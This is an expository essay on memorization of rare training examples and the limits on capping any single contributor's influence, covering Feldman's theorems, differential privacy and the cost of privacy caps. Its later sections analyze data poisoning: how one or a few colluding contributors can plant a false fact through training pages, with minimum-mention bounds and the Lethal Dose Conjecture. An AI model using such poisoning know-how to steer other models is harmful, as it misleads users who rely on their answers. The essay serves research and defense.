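# Long-tail memorization and whether a capable model can limit the influence of single contributors

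## What is meant by rare cases, memorization and influence

A model memorizes a training example when its answer on that example would change if it were retrained without it. Memorization matters most for rare cases, where the training data contain only one or a few relevant examples and nothing else from which the model could work out the answer. Whoever supplied such an example therefore appears to have considerable influence over what the model tells people. Learning theorists, privacy researchers and security researchers have each studied part of the question of whether a model can be good on rare cases without any single supplier of data having much effect on it.

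Take a small town. One contributor, a local historian, has written one page about it. The page is in a language model's training data, and those data contain nothing else on the town. Somebody asks the model who founded the place. If the model has picked up the page, it gives the name on the page. If it hasn't, it guesses, and a guess at the founder of a small town is nearly always wrong. (The town returns throughout this section; all figures for it are purely illustrative.)

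### The long tail

Knowing about one small town barely changes a model's overall accuracy. But there are so many small towns, minor officials and little-used drugs that together they make up a sizeable share of what people ask about. Researchers use the term "long tail" for kinds of cases that are individually rare but common when taken together.

The standard mathematical description is Zipf's law, under which the frequency of the i-th most common kind is proportional to 1/i. The second kind is half as common as the first, and the thousandth is a thousandth as common. Because 1/i falls slowly, the rare kinds together always make up a non-negligible share of the data. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) considers a dataset of 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 kinds. Under Zipf's law, the most common kind accounts for nearly 9% of the data, while the kinds that each have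 a frequency below 1 in 50,000 together account for about 21%. Feldman reports that about 17% of the examples, some 8,500, will be the only one of their kind.

He uses "subpopulation" to mean a group of similar cases that share an answer. Photographs of one bird species could form one, as could all the ways of asking who founded the town. Subpopulations need not match categories that a person would name, since they depend on what the learning algorithm treats as similar. A singleton, such as the historian's page, is the only training example from its subpopulation.

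A singleton may be worth learning or it may be junk. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) criticize work on memorization for grouping valid but unusual examples with noise and errors, and propose treating rare classes separately from both. The distinction is good but hard to apply to singletons, where it would help most. The historian may have the founder right or may have confused him with his grandson, and a learner with no second page to compare has no way to tell.

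### Memorization and influence as differences

Feldman also supplied the definition of memorization that most later work uses. Let S be a training set in which each example i has an input xᵢ and a label yᵢ, and let h be the model that a training algorithm produces. Training involves chance (random starting weights, for instance), so h varies from run to run, and the probabilities below range over those runs. The memorization score of example i is

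Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ] when h is trained on S, minus Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ] when h is trained on S without example i.

Suppose that 90% of models trained with the historian's page give the name on it, and that 2% of models trained without it give the same name. The score is 0.88. Feldman suggests counting a label as memorized when the score exceeds some fixed constant such as 0.5, so this one counts. A page on the legendary founder of Rome would score near zero, because models answer that question correctly with or without any particular page. The score measures how much an answer depends on one example, not whether the model can answer correctly. The historian's page would still score 0.88 if she had the founder wrong, because the score doesn't depend on whether the name is true.

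Feldman proves that the memorization score, averaged over examples and datasets, equals the gap between a model's accuracy on its training data and on fresh data, up to a difference of one example in the size of the training set. That gap is also the usual measure of overfitting, but Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023) argue in *SoK*, a survey of the competing definitions, that memorization and overfitting are different. The average does not show which examples a model has memorized, and memorizing some of them improves accuracy on new cases, whereas people use "overfitting" to mean a loss of accuracy on new cases.

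Influence is the same difference measured on another case. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) defines the influence of example i on a case z, with input x and correct answer y, as the probability that h(x) = y with i in the training data minus the probability without it. When z is example i itself, this is the memorization score, which is why some authors call memorization self-influence. Users rarely give a model a training page word for word. They ask about the founder in their own phrasing, perhaps in another language, so the page helps them only if it also influences the answers to those questions. Influence here also includes the effect of altering an example instead of removing it, which can be measured with the same comparison.

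Measuring influence exactly is impractical even for modest models. Feldman and Zhang estimate that it would take millions of training runs on a dataset of 50,000 examples. They instead trained thousands of models, each on a random 70% of the data, and for every example compared the models trained with it to those trained without it. For ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they trained 2,000 models. Training a large language model that many times would take too much computation, so experiments on language models tend to plant a few chosen texts in the training data and look for their effect.

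### Memorization without recitation

Public argument about memorization mostly uses the word in a different sense, for models that reproduce long passages of their training data word for word, which creates copyright and privacy problems. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, study this verbatim memorization and distinguish it from the recall of facts. Either can occur without the other. A model may name the town's founder but be unable to recite one sentence of the page. It may also recite a software licence that appears ten thousand times in the training data. Removing any single copy of that licence changes nothing, so every copy has a memorization score of about zero.

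Huang and colleagues tested whether a model can recite a passage after seeing it once. They took partly trained models from Pythia, a family of open research models, inserted a new passage once into further training, and checked over the next 200 steps how far the model could continue it. The largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, managed at most about 12 tokens (words or pieces of words), and fewer when training batches were larger. The researchers conclude that when a model appears to have memorized a passage verbatim after a single exposure, the passage probably was template text, had near-duplicates that the count missed, or was something the model could have completed anyway.

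These models are small by present standards, and larger and better-trained models memorized more in the same experiments, so the conclusion may not apply to current systems. Even if it does, we can infer little from it about the town, because a founder's name is much shorter than 12 tokens.

### Two ways to cap influence

Uniform stability, the simpler cap, guarantees that changing any one example shifts the model's prediction on any case by at most a fixed amount γ. The shift is the largest change in the probability of any set of answers. With γ = 0.05, the historian's page can raise the probability of the name on it from 2% to at most 7%. Feldman points out that, under this guarantee, no example can have a memorization score above γ.

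Differential privacy caps the ratio instead of the difference. For any two datasets S and S′ that differ in one example, and any set of outcomes O, a training algorithm A must satisfy

Pr[A(S) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(S′) ∈ O] + δ.

A small ε means a strict cap, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. The outcome can be the entire trained model or, in a weaker version that Feldman uses, only its prediction on one case. Leaving δ aside, ε = 0.1 lets the historian's page raise the probability of its answer from 2% to at most 2.2%. The limit is 5.4% at ε = 1 and 40% at ε = 3. Because the cap is a multiple of the starting probability, it is most restrictive for answers that start out improbable, and the correct answer on a rare case is usually one of those.

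Differential privacy also limits the effect of changing several examples, a property called group privacy. If S and S′ differ in ℓ examples, one can get from S to S′ by changing one example at a time. Each change contributes a factor of at most e^ε, so the guarantee for all ℓ changes has a factor of e^(ℓε), with a larger allowance in place of δ. At ε = 0.1, the factor for ten pages about the town is e, or about 2.7, which is still a real limit. For fifty pages it is about 148, which puts the ceiling for a starting probability of 2% above 100%. The actual effect of fifty pages might be much smaller, but differential privacy does not guarantee that it will be.

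### Why anyone wants a cap

The original reason for limiting a single contributor's influence was privacy. *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) describes a promise from the data holder to each person in the data that taking part will not affect them, for good or ill. Its example is a medical study that finds that smoking causes cancer. The study would reach that finding with or without any given smoker, so no smoker loses anything by joining. The example works because thousands of patients support the same conclusion. By contrast, a model can learn who founded the town only if one particular person takes part.

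Security is a second reason to limit influence. In a poisoning attack, someone adds training data meant to change a model's behaviour against its developer's intent. In some experiments, a small number of documents has been enough. A cap on influence limits such attacks even if nobody identifies the bad documents.

The third reason comes from economics and concerns honesty. McSherry and Talwar (2007), in *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, studied mechanisms, which are rules that turn people's reports into an outcome, as an auction turns bids into a price. People may misreport to get a better outcome, but McSherry and Talwar observed that they have little to gain from it when the mechanism is differentially private. The lecture notes *Differential Privacy in Game Theory and Mechanism Design* (2014) give a short proof. If each outcome is scored from 0 to 1 by how much a person likes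 it, and δ = 0, then telling the truth gives her an expected score of at least e^(−ε) times what a lie would give. Since e^(−ε) is at least 1 − ε and no score exceeds 1, the lie gains her at most ε. This holds whatever everybody else reports, so economists call truth-telling an approximately dominant strategy. Small coalitions also have little to gain, by the group version of the same bound.

Suppose the historian wants her great-grandfather to be remembered as the founder. If the model would name him with 2% probability after training on an honest page, a dishonest page could raise that to at most 2.2% (with ε = 0.1), which is too small a gain to justify the effort.

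The inequality applies to honest pages too. Nissim, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz (2010), in *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, raised this objection in general form, pointing out that when each person's influence is that small, every report is approximately optimal, including a lie. A cap removes the reason to lie without adding a reason to tell the truth. This can be acceptable in an auction with thousands of bidders if most people report honestly by default, since the price depends on all of them together. In the town's case, the model has only the one honest page to learn from.

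### One example is not one contributor

Dwork and Roth describe a database in which each row holds one person's data. In training data for language models, a row is usually a document or a stretch of text, and one contributor may have written thousands of them. The fifty pages above, for example, could all be the historian's. A guarantee of e^ε per example weakens to e^(ℓε) for a contributor with ℓ examples.

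Copying causes a mismatch in the other direction. If twenty websites copy the historian's page, the training data contain twenty-one mentions of the founder from twenty-one contributors, all of which trace back to one person. Each copy's memorization score drops to about zero because deleting one leaves twenty, but the model's answer depends on the historian as much as before. A low score is therefore no evidence that the answer has many independent sources. Usynin and colleagues report an argument that this insensitivity to duplicates makes the leave-one-out score the right tool for measuring the memorization of rare data, which may still be true. A cap per contributor requires knowing who wrote what, which is hard on the open web because people can publish under as many names as they like.

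Whether a capable model can limit the influence of single contributors depends on two claims. The first is that usefulness on rare cases requires memorization, and Feldman proved a version of this for an idealized learner. The second is that memorization allows steering, meaning that a contributor can choose what to submit so that the model gives the answer she wants. The second claim does not follow from the definitions, because a memorization score compares the historian's page with no page, whereas steering compares her page with a different one she could have written. If nothing else in the training data bears on the founder (an uncontested case), inferring steering from memorization seems to be a small step. If ten other pages support a different founder (a contested case), a model might give her answer when prompted with her own page and the other answer to everybody else.

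## The view that memorizing rare examples is necessary

Feldman argued that memorizing the labels of rare examples is necessary on long-tailed data, because a learner that does not will do worse on new cases than one that does. Machine learning courses used to teach that a model should not fit its training data too closely, since a model that reproduces every label, including the wrong ones, has presumably learned noise along with the patterns. Developers therefore use regularization, which penalizes complexity and so discourages a model from fitting the oddest examples. Yet deep neural networks do well even though they fit their training data closely. Feldman notes that they typically reach 95 to 100% accuracy on their training data, often with only 50 to 80% on new data, and that they can fit ImageNet with over 90% accuracy even when all its labels are random. His argument goes further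 than earlier theory, which had shown that such close fitting can be harmless.

### Feldman's model

The model begins with a list of N cases, each with one correct label. At first, each case is a single point, such as one exact question, with no similarity to any other. The model draws a frequency for each case at random from a known list (the prior), then rescales the frequencies to sum to 1. The training set consists of n random draws from the cases at these frequencies, with their correct labels. Test questions follow the same frequencies.

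The learner may be given the prior, for instance that a handful of cases are common and many thousands are rare. But it isn't given the frequency of each case, which it can only estimate from the training set. It also starts with a probability distribution over possible labelling rules. Feldman is mainly interested in distributions where some labels help little in predicting others, as when knowing the founders of a thousand towns hardly helps to predict the founder of the next one.

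He averages a learner's error over everything random in this set-up and compares it with the lowest error any learner could achieve from the same information. That lowest error can be high, since even the best learner has to guess at cases that aren't in the training set. The best learner gives each case in the training set the label it saw, and every other case the most probable label. It memorizes the whole training set, and it doesn't need to know the prior to do so.

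### What one unlearned case costs

Feldman's main theorem puts a price on each departure from this strategy. For any learning algorithm,

error ≥ lowest possible error + τ₁u₁ + τ₂u₂ + … + τₙuₙ.

Here u_ℓ is the expected number of cases that appear exactly ℓ times in the training set and that the trained model still gets wrong. The factor τ_ℓ is the expected frequency of a case, given that it appeared ℓ times:

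τ_ℓ = E[α^(ℓ+1) · (1−α)^(n−ℓ)] / E[α^ℓ · (1−α)^(n−ℓ)],

where E averages over the frequencies α that a case might have. For a singleton, τ₁ is the share of future questions that we should expect to be about it, having seen it once. If the model gets the singleton wrong, it loses that share.

The proof starts from the model's assumption that labels and frequencies are independent, so a label carries no information about how common its case is. Once we know how often a case appeared, the other examples add no information either. By Bayes' rule, each candidate frequency α then has a weight proportional to its prior probability times α^ℓ(1−α)^(n−ℓ), and the average of α under these weights is τ_ℓ. A learner's expected error is the sum, over all cases, of the probability of a wrong answer times the case's expected frequency. On a case in the training set, the best learner makes no error, so a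 wrong answer adds the full τ_ℓ to the gap between the actual learner's error and the best learner's. On a case outside it, no learner can do better than the most probable label. The gap is therefore at least the sum in the theorem. The argument applies to each training set separately, so the result doesn't depend on an unlucky draw.

The theorem is about fitting, meaning that the model labels its own training examples correctly. It does not by itself show that the model must memorize them in the sense of the memorization score. If every town bore its founder's name, a model could fit the historian's page without memorizing it. Fitting requires memorization only when the model cannot work out the label from the rest of the data. According to Feldman, this can happen because there is no pattern to find, or because a simple pattern exists but is computationally too hard to find. Cryptographers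 can construct labelling rules of the second kind.

### Useful and useless singletons

Feldman argues that a learner should memorize even rare cases that almost certainly won't come up again, because it can't tell them apart from rare cases that will. He illustrates this with a prior that has only two levels. There are n/2 cases with frequency 1/n, which he calls atypical, and n²/2 cases with frequency 1/n², which he calls outliers. Each group makes up half of the data.

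If n = 50,000, there are 25,000 atypical cases, each accounting for one question in 50,000, and 1.25 billion outliers, each accounting for one question in 2.5 billion. About 25,000 training examples come from each group. Almost all the outliers in the training set appear only once. Some atypical cases repeat, but a fraction 1/e of the 25,000, or about 9,200, appear exactly once. The training set therefore contains about 34,200 singletons, of which about 27%, the atypical cases, are worth knowing. A model could forget the other 73% and miss at most about one more question in 100,000.

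In this model, a learner can't tell the two kinds of singleton apart from the training set, because both appear once and their labels carry no information about frequency. Every singleton therefore has the same expected frequency, which is 27% of 1/n plus a negligible amount for the outliers, so τ₁ is about 0.27/n. A learner that gets half of its training examples wrong then loses at least 0.5n × 0.27/n in accuracy, or more than 13 percentage points, even if all its mistakes are on singletons, where each mistake reduces accuracy the least. If the learner knew the true frequencies, it could skip the outliers with almost no loss of accuracy.

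A model has to memorize the 9,200 useful singletons because their labels are unpredictable, whether or not anyone can identify which singletons are useful. It has to memorize the 25,000 useless ones only because they can't be distinguished from the rest. A better filter for junk would therefore reduce how much the model has to memorize, but the model would still depend on a single source for each useful case.

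Real examples carry some clues about whether they will be useful later. A page about a town of 20,000 people probably answers more future questions than a page about somebody's garden shed, and a learner could use the difference. Li and colleagues describe diagnostic tests, due to Carlini and others, that distinguish valid rare examples from outliers. Models classify the valid examples more robustly when an adversary perturbs the input, and separately trained models agree on them more. These tests mostly concern whether an example is valid, though, and a valid example may never matter again. Feldman's assumption that a single appearance is all the learner has to go on is too strong for real data, but it is a fair approximation for many obscure facts.

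The two-level prior also shows why standard learning theory leads to the opposite conclusion. That theory bounds a model's error on new data using quantities such as Rademacher complexity (roughly, how well a class of models can fit random labels) or average stability. Feldman shows that a developer who used either of these to decide how many labels to memorize would memorize none of the singletons. A bound that doesn't depend on the prior must hold even when every singleton is an outlier and memorizing them would not help.

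### The loss under Zipf's law

The two-level prior is artificial, but Zipf's law gives a similar result. With 50,000 cases and 50,000 examples, Feldman calculates that τ₁, the average frequency of a singleton, is about 0.47/n. This is about five times the frequency of the rarest case, 0.09/n. About 17% of the examples are singletons, so getting all of them wrong would add 0.17 × 0.47, or about 8 percentage points, to the error rate.

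A learner that guesses among ten equally likely classes is right a tenth of the time, which reduces the loss to about 7 points, on top of the best possible learner's 15% error. With two classes, the loss is 4 points on top of an 8.5% error. Questions such as who founded a town have so many possible answers that guessing barely reduces the loss from the full 8 points.

In general, the error added by ignoring singletons depends on how much of the data comes from cases with frequencies around 1/n. Feldman proves that τ₁ is at least 1/(5n) times the total weight of the cases whose frequencies lie between 1/(3n) and 2/n. Much more common cases will usually appear several times, and much rarer ones will probably never come up again. If no cases have frequencies near 1/n, ignoring singletons adds negligible error.

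These figures include only the benefit a memorized example has for its own case. They may understate the total benefit if cases share components, as they do in language. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, a theoretical paper from 2025, studies a model in which inputs combine several features, some of them rare. In that model, a learner that memorizes its training data can recover a significant fraction of the rare features and then handle new combinations of them. By analogy, a language model that learned the founder's name from the historian's page might also answer a question that links him to a battle described on another page. Feldman's model would not include that as a benefit of memorizing the historian's page.

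### Wrong labels

The theorem assumes that every training label is correct. Feldman extends it to allow incorrect labels, and finds that the error added by not fitting a singleton is then multiplied by a "confidence margin". This is the probability that the observed label is correct minus the probability of the most likely alternative, given all the data. If the historian has a 70% chance of being right about the founder and the next most likely name has a 5% chance, the margin is 0.65, so not fitting her page adds 0.65 × τ₁ to the error.

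Memorizing an observed label can be the best strategy even when the label is probably wrong. Suppose there are ten classes, all equally likely beforehand, and that for 80% of the examples someone has replaced the correct label with one picked at random from the ten. A random pick is right a tenth of the time, so an observed label has a 28% chance of being correct and a 72% chance of being wrong. Each of the other nine labels has only an 8% chance of being correct, a margin of 0.2, so memorizing the observed label is the best strategy for a singleton with no other evidence.

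If a mislabelled example belongs to a case with many correctly labelled ones, however, the learner can infer the right answer from those, and Feldman notes that memorizing the wrong label may then do harm. His argument therefore supports believing a single source when it is the only evidence about a case, but not when it contradicts many others. He adds that most benchmark datasets contain few mislabelled examples, and that these are mainly atypical. He thinks this is why developers have ended up with training methods that memorize aggressively.

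### From single questions to subpopulations

Treating a case as a single point simplifies the mathematics, but it doesn't describe photographs or text, where users rarely repeat a training example exactly. For such data, fitting individual training examples doesn't by itself improve accuracy on new inputs. Any accurate model could be changed to give wrong outputs on the exact training examples and nowhere else, and its accuracy on new inputs would be unchanged.

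Feldman solves this by replacing each point with a subpopulation that shares one label, and by requiring the model to treat a training example much as it treats the rest of the subpopulation. He calls this coupling. Let λ₁ be a number between 0 and 1 such that the model's distribution of answers on a singleton differs by at most 1 − λ₁ (measured as in uniform stability) from its distribution on a random member of the same subpopulation. The theorem then holds with λ₁τ₁ in place of τ₁, and likewise for cases seen more often. With λ₁ = 1, the model answers every question about the founder exactly as it answers on the page. With λ₁ = 0.5, the guaranteed increase in error from not fitting the page is half as large.

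When coupling is weak, the bound is also weak, because the model's performance on the page is then a poor predictor of its performance on the subpopulation.

The strength of coupling depends on the learner. It is perfect for a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training example, provided that members of a subpopulation are always closer to each other than to anything else. Feldman also proves that it is strong for linear classifiers that separate classes by a wide margin, when the data have so many dimensions that subpopulations barely overlap in direction. In his example, on the order of n² dimensions are enough for n training examples. For 50,000 examples that would be billions, far more than real systems use to represent an input, although fewer might also be enough. He has no proof for neural networks, but he argues that their last layer resembles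 both kinds of learner and that they therefore probably behave similarly. In experiments, he and Zhang later found many pairs of training and test images that behave this way.

### What a cap on memorization costs

Feldman then turns the theorem into a statement about learners that cannot memorize much. Suppose that no training example can have a memorization score above γ, as is true of any learner with uniform stability γ. Let p be the probability of the likeliest label for a singleton, judging from the rest of the data. Without the singleton, the learner gives the right label with probability at most p on average, and with it at most p + γ. Its error therefore exceeds the lowest possible error by at least

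τ₁ × the expected sum, over all singletons, of (confidence margin) × (1 − p − γ).

Assuming the Zipf figures, ten equally likely classes and correct labels, a cap of γ = 0.05 causes a loss of about 6.8 percentage points. A learner that memorized nothing would lose about 7.2 points, so this cap removes nearly all the benefit of having seen the singletons.

A similar bound holds even for a very weak form of differential privacy. Feldman considers a guarantee that protects only the label of each example, and only against someone who sees the model's answer to a single question. Under this guarantee, changing a singleton's label can raise the probability of any answer to at most e^ε times its original value, plus δ. Averaged over the labels that the singleton might have, the probability that the model gives the correct one is therefore at most e^ε·p + δ. The bound on the loss is then the same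 as before, with e^ε·p + δ in place of p + γ. Stronger forms of differential privacy include this guarantee, so the bound applies to them too.

The bound depends heavily on the number of possible answers. With ten equally likely classes, the Zipf loss is at least 5.8 points for ε = 1, and the bound disappears at ε = 2.3, where e^ε·p reaches 1. With a thousand equally likely names, e^ε·p is still only 1% at ε = 2.3, and the bound doesn't disappear until ε = 6.9. A guarantee that allows good accuracy in sorting photographs into ten classes may therefore ruin accuracy in recalling names. Feldman adds that group privacy extends the result from singletons to cases with a few examples.

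The loss also falls unevenly on different groups. Feldman works through three settings, all with ten classes, Zipf frequencies and a cap of 0.5 on the memorization score:

| Subpopulations | Training examples | Error of the best learner | Extra error from the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 50,000 | 1.8% | 1.5 points |
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 11.3% | 3.5 points |
| 25,000 | 50,000 | 10.7% | 3.1 points |

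Combining the first two settings gives a dataset of 60,000 examples, five-sixths from a majority group and one-sixth from a minority. Both groups have the same variety of cases, but the minority has fewer examples of each and so depends more on cases seen only once or a few times. A single cap for everyone hurts the minority more than twice as much as it hurts the majority. The same happens to the more varied of two groups of equal size, as in the first and third rows. The groups might be speakers of a widely used language and speakers of a small one. Feldman suggests that a developer could even out the losses by setting a looser cap for the group that suffers more, though its members would then have less privacy.

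A recent experiment on images fits this pattern. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a regularizer designed to stop memorization and tests it on ImageNet-LT, a version of ImageNet in which some classes deliberately have few training photographs. An image model trained with the regularizer failed to learn classes with fewer than about 80 photographs. Its accuracy on larger classes rose in some cases but not others.

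The damage appears to extend well beyond singletons, since it affects classes with 80 photographs. Part of the explanation may be that a class of that size contains many subpopulations (a bird in flight, a bird in the snow), some of which appear only once. But such a strong regularizer may also have damaged other aspects of learning, and the comparison can't separate that damage from the effect of suppressing memorization. The comparison supports the claim that suppressing memorization does the most damage to rare classes, but it is weaker evidence for the size of the loss that Feldman's formula predicts.

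### Why keeping the label is not enough

In Feldman's model, a learner has to retain the answer, such as the founder's name, but might discard everything else on the page. *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun, Feldman and colleagues, 2020) proves that for some tasks a learner must retain nearly the whole example, including parts irrelevant to any question.

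Their simpler task is an abstract version of predicting the next word. Each subpopulation has its own reference string of d random bits. A training example consists of the subpopulation's identifier and the beginning of its string, cut off at a random point, with some bits flipped by noise. The label is the next bit, which may also be flipped. At test time the learner receives an identifier and a new noisy beginning, of a different length, and must predict the next bit.

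When a subpopulation has only one training example, the learner has to keep every bit of it, because the test question may stop at any point and any bit could be the answer. Some of the bits are wrong because of the noise. With a second example, the learner could compare the two and notice where they disagree, but with only one it has no way to find the errors, so it keeps them too.

Brown and colleagues measure memorization as the number of bits of information the trained model gives about the training set to an observer who already knows the data distribution, including the true reference strings, but has not seen the training set. Formally, this is the mutual information between the dataset and the model, conditional on the distribution. Anything the observer learns is by definition irrelevant to the task, since it concerns only the chance details of this particular sample. If the strings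 are 1,000 bits long and noise flips one bit in ten, an average singleton is about 500 bits long, and its pattern of errors contains about 235 bits of information. The theorem implies that for long strings, as a learner's accuracy approaches the best possible, its model must contain almost all of this information for almost every singleton.

The other task resembles image labelling. Each subpopulation is a cluster of d-bit strings that share fixed values at a small, random set of positions and are random everywhere else. The learner has to name the cluster that a new string comes from. With 1,000 singletons and strings of 10,000 bits, the paper's formula fixes about 3.5% of the positions. Two strings from the same cluster then agree in about 51.7% of positions, compared with about 50% for strings from different clusters. The best strategy is to find the training example that agrees most with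 the new string and name its cluster. Because the evidence for a match is spread thinly across the string, the learner can't discard many bits without confusing one cluster with another, even though more than 96% of the bits are irrelevant to the string's cluster.

For this second task, Brown and colleagues prove that the model must contain a constant fraction of the information in the singletons. They only conjecture that the fraction approaches 100%, as they prove it does for next-symbol prediction.

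Both proofs rely mainly on singletons. Brown and colleagues turn the learning problem into a game between Alice and Bob. Alice has one example from each of k subpopulations. Bob has a new question about one of them, but Alice doesn't know which. She may send him a single message, and he must then answer. If some learning algorithm is accurate on the full task, Alice can add invented examples from other subpopulations to her k examples until the collection looks like an ordinary training set with k singletons, run the algorithm and send Bob the resulting model. He will answer well, because the model is accurate on singletons. Therefore, if every successful message in the game has to contain a lot of information about Alice's examples, so does every accurate model.

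It remains to show that the message must be informative. In the next-symbol game, if Alice's string reaches as far as Bob's question and noise hasn't changed the relevant bits, Bob is right exactly when he outputs Alice's bit at that position. If he is nearly always right in these cases, wherever the question stops, then someone with the message could reconstruct nearly all of Alice's string, so the message must contain that information in some form. The argument doesn't depend on how Alice produced the message, so the theorem covers every training method and every type of model.

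An attacker might need an unrealistic amount of computation to extract a string that a model contains in this sense, so Brown and colleagues also tested extraction experimentally. They generated synthetic data for the cluster task, trained logistic regression and neural network classifiers to high accuracy, and tried to reconstruct the singletons by querying the classifiers, for instance by searching for the input that a classifier assigned most confidently to a given cluster. On average they recovered over 97% of the singletons' bits. These were simple classifiers trained on data designed for the purpose, so the figure can't be applied to language models.

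The consequences for capping influence are worse than in Feldman's earlier model. Differential privacy limits how much information a model can contain about its training set, so on these tasks a strict privacy guarantee is incompatible with near-optimal accuracy. The model also has to retain the kind of information that people would most want to protect. If the historian's page mentions her telephone number, a learner that can't tell which details will matter has no basis for keeping the founder's name but dropping the number. A person can tell the two apart, and a language model trained on millions of other pages presumably can too. Brown and colleagues rule out this kind of help by assuming that subpopulations are independent, which they concede is a significant simplification for language and images. They expect weaker versions of the result to hold without this assumption, as long as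 examples mix useful and irrelevant details and the learner can't separate them.

Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025), in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, extend these results to subpopulations with more than one example. In one task, a learner must decide whether a point comes from a particular cluster or from background noise, both normally distributed in d dimensions. With one example of the cluster, any reasonably accurate learner must retain an amount of irrelevant information proportional to d. With k examples, the minimum falls to roughly d/k in total, and simple algorithms come close to it.

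Feldman and colleagues also explain why such a simple task might bear on language models. A language model classifies contexts by the word that comes next and represents similar contexts as nearby points, so its data look like a large collection of clusters, many of them rare. The model must therefore repeatedly recognize that a new question belongs with one or two training passages. This is an argument from resemblance, since nobody has proved that the representations inside language models satisfy the theorem's assumptions. In the version of their result that covers a whole collection of clusters, the clusters with the fewest examples add the most to what the model must retain.

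## The view that memorization lets a few contributors steer rare cases

If a model can learn who founded a town only from one historian's page, it will usually repeat whatever name she puts there. The argument that memorization lets a contributor steer the model assumes that the rest of the training data contain nothing about the founder, and that the model can't tell an honest page from a dishonest one.

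### From an honest page to a dishonest one

Suppose that, given everything else in the training data, M names are equally likely to be the founder's. An honest contributor writes a page with the true name, and a model trained on it gives that name with probability p, averaged over the M possibilities. A dishonest contributor instead picks one of the M names at random and writes an otherwise identical page. Each of the M names is equally likely to appear on the page in both cases, so the model also gives the dishonest contributor's name with probability p. For example, if the model is right 90% of the time after one honest mention, it also repeats a dishonest contributor's randomly chosen name 90% of the time after one mention.

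A real contributor would have a particular name in mind, and the learner might resist that one. But because the success rate averages 90% across names, fewer than a fifth of them can have a rate below 50%.

A memorization score compares training with the historian's page to training without it, whereas steering concerns the difference between two pages she could have written. Feldman proves a lemma that helps connect the two. Without the page, the model's probabilities for the M names add up to at most 1, so it matches a randomly drawn name with probability at most 1/M. With the page, it matches with probability p. The average memorization score is the difference between these two probabilities, which is at least p − 1/M. For p = 0.9 and M = 10,000, this lower bound is 0.8999.

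Comparing two pages that give different names yields nearly the same number. After training on a page that names A, the model gives A a probability of 0.9 and the other 9,999 names about 0.00001 each. If the contributor names B instead, B gets a probability of 0.9 instead of about 0.00001.

Feldman mentions that uniform stability helps make predictions robust to poisoning. The loss of accuracy described in the previous section therefore applies to this defence too. With γ = 0.05, honest and dishonest pages face the same limit, so the model's accuracy on the founder can rise from 0.01% to at most 5.01%.

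### Several mentions

The argument still applies if a developer makes the model wait for several mentions before it adopts an answer. If the model gives the right name with probability p after ℓ honest pages, then ℓ colluding contributors can agree on a random name, write the pages that honest people would have written, and succeed with probability p.

Differential privacy puts a lower limit on ℓ. The bound below assumes the weak, label-only guarantee from the previous section, with δ = 0. It is calculated from Feldman's remark about group privacy, but he does not state it himself.

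Start with ℓ pages that all name A. The trained model's probabilities for the M names average at most 1/M. Now change all ℓ pages so that they name B. By group privacy, this multiplies the probability of B by at most e^(ℓε). Averaging over all the names that B might be,

p ≤ e^(ℓε)/M, and therefore ℓ ≥ ln(pM)/ε.

For 90% accuracy, the minimum number of mentions is:

| Equally likely answers (M) | ε = 1 | ε = 0.1 |
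|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 22 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 92 |
| 10,000,000 | 17 | 161 |

The number of mentions a model needs depends more on the strictness of the cap than on the number of possible answers. Dividing ε by ten requires about ten times as many mentions, while multiplying the number of possible answers by a thousand adds only about seven at ε = 1. For a model to reach 90% accuracy from a single mention with 10,000 possible names, ε would have to be at least 9.1. A cap that loose barely limits a single contributor, since one page can multiply the probability of an answer by 9,000.

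These are minimums, and a real private learner may need many more mentions. The inequality applies to both honest people and colluders, because it doesn't depend on whether the pages are true. At ε = 1 and M = 10,000, five contributors can get the model to learn a name at most 1.5% of the time, whether they are colluding to plant a random name or honestly reporting the right one. A developer can choose how many mentions the model needs, but cannot set a lower number for honest contributors than for colluders. If the cap applies to documents instead of contributors, the historian can write all the pages herself, without accomplices.

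### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

In these calculations, only the colluders wrote about the town. If honest pages about it also exist, the colluders need enough poisoned examples to overcome them. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) conjecture a general limit on how much poisoning a learner can tolerate. If the most data-efficient learner needs n clean examples to answer a question accurately, then no learner trained on N examples can tolerate more than N/n poisoned ones, up to a constant factor. Their intuition is that if N/n of the N examples are poisoned, a random draw of n examples will contain one poisoned example on average, and a learner needs n examples to understand the task at all.

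The formal version considers one question at a time and defines n as the smallest number of clean examples from which some learner answers that question correctly with at least a fixed probability. The claim is that, for every training set size N and every learner, an adversary who knows the data distribution can reduce the probability of the correct answer to chance by inserting and removing on the order of N/n examples on average. The claim covers only learners that respond sensibly to their data. For example, swapping two labels on all the relevant training examples must also swap the learner's probabilities for those two answers. This excludes a model that gives the same answer regardless of its training data.

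Wang and colleagues work with single questions because some are much harder than others. For example, a handwritten 1 is usually easier to recognize than an 8, so they expect the two to withstand different amounts of poisoning. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found such differences in experiments and could use a model trained only on clean data to predict which test cases were easy or hard to poison. They criticize existing evaluations for reporting average success over randomly selected targets, which obscures these differences.

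The conjecture has been proved only in special cases. One of them, which Wang and colleagues call instance memorization, closely resembles the town example. It has m equally common inputs with unrelated labels, so a learner must guess the label of any input it hasn't seen. After n clean examples, the probability that a given input hasn't appeared is (1 − 1/m)ⁿ. With 50,000 towns and 10,000 possible founders, 90% accuracy therefore takes about 115,000 examples, or 2.3 per town. For a given accuracy, n is proportional to m.

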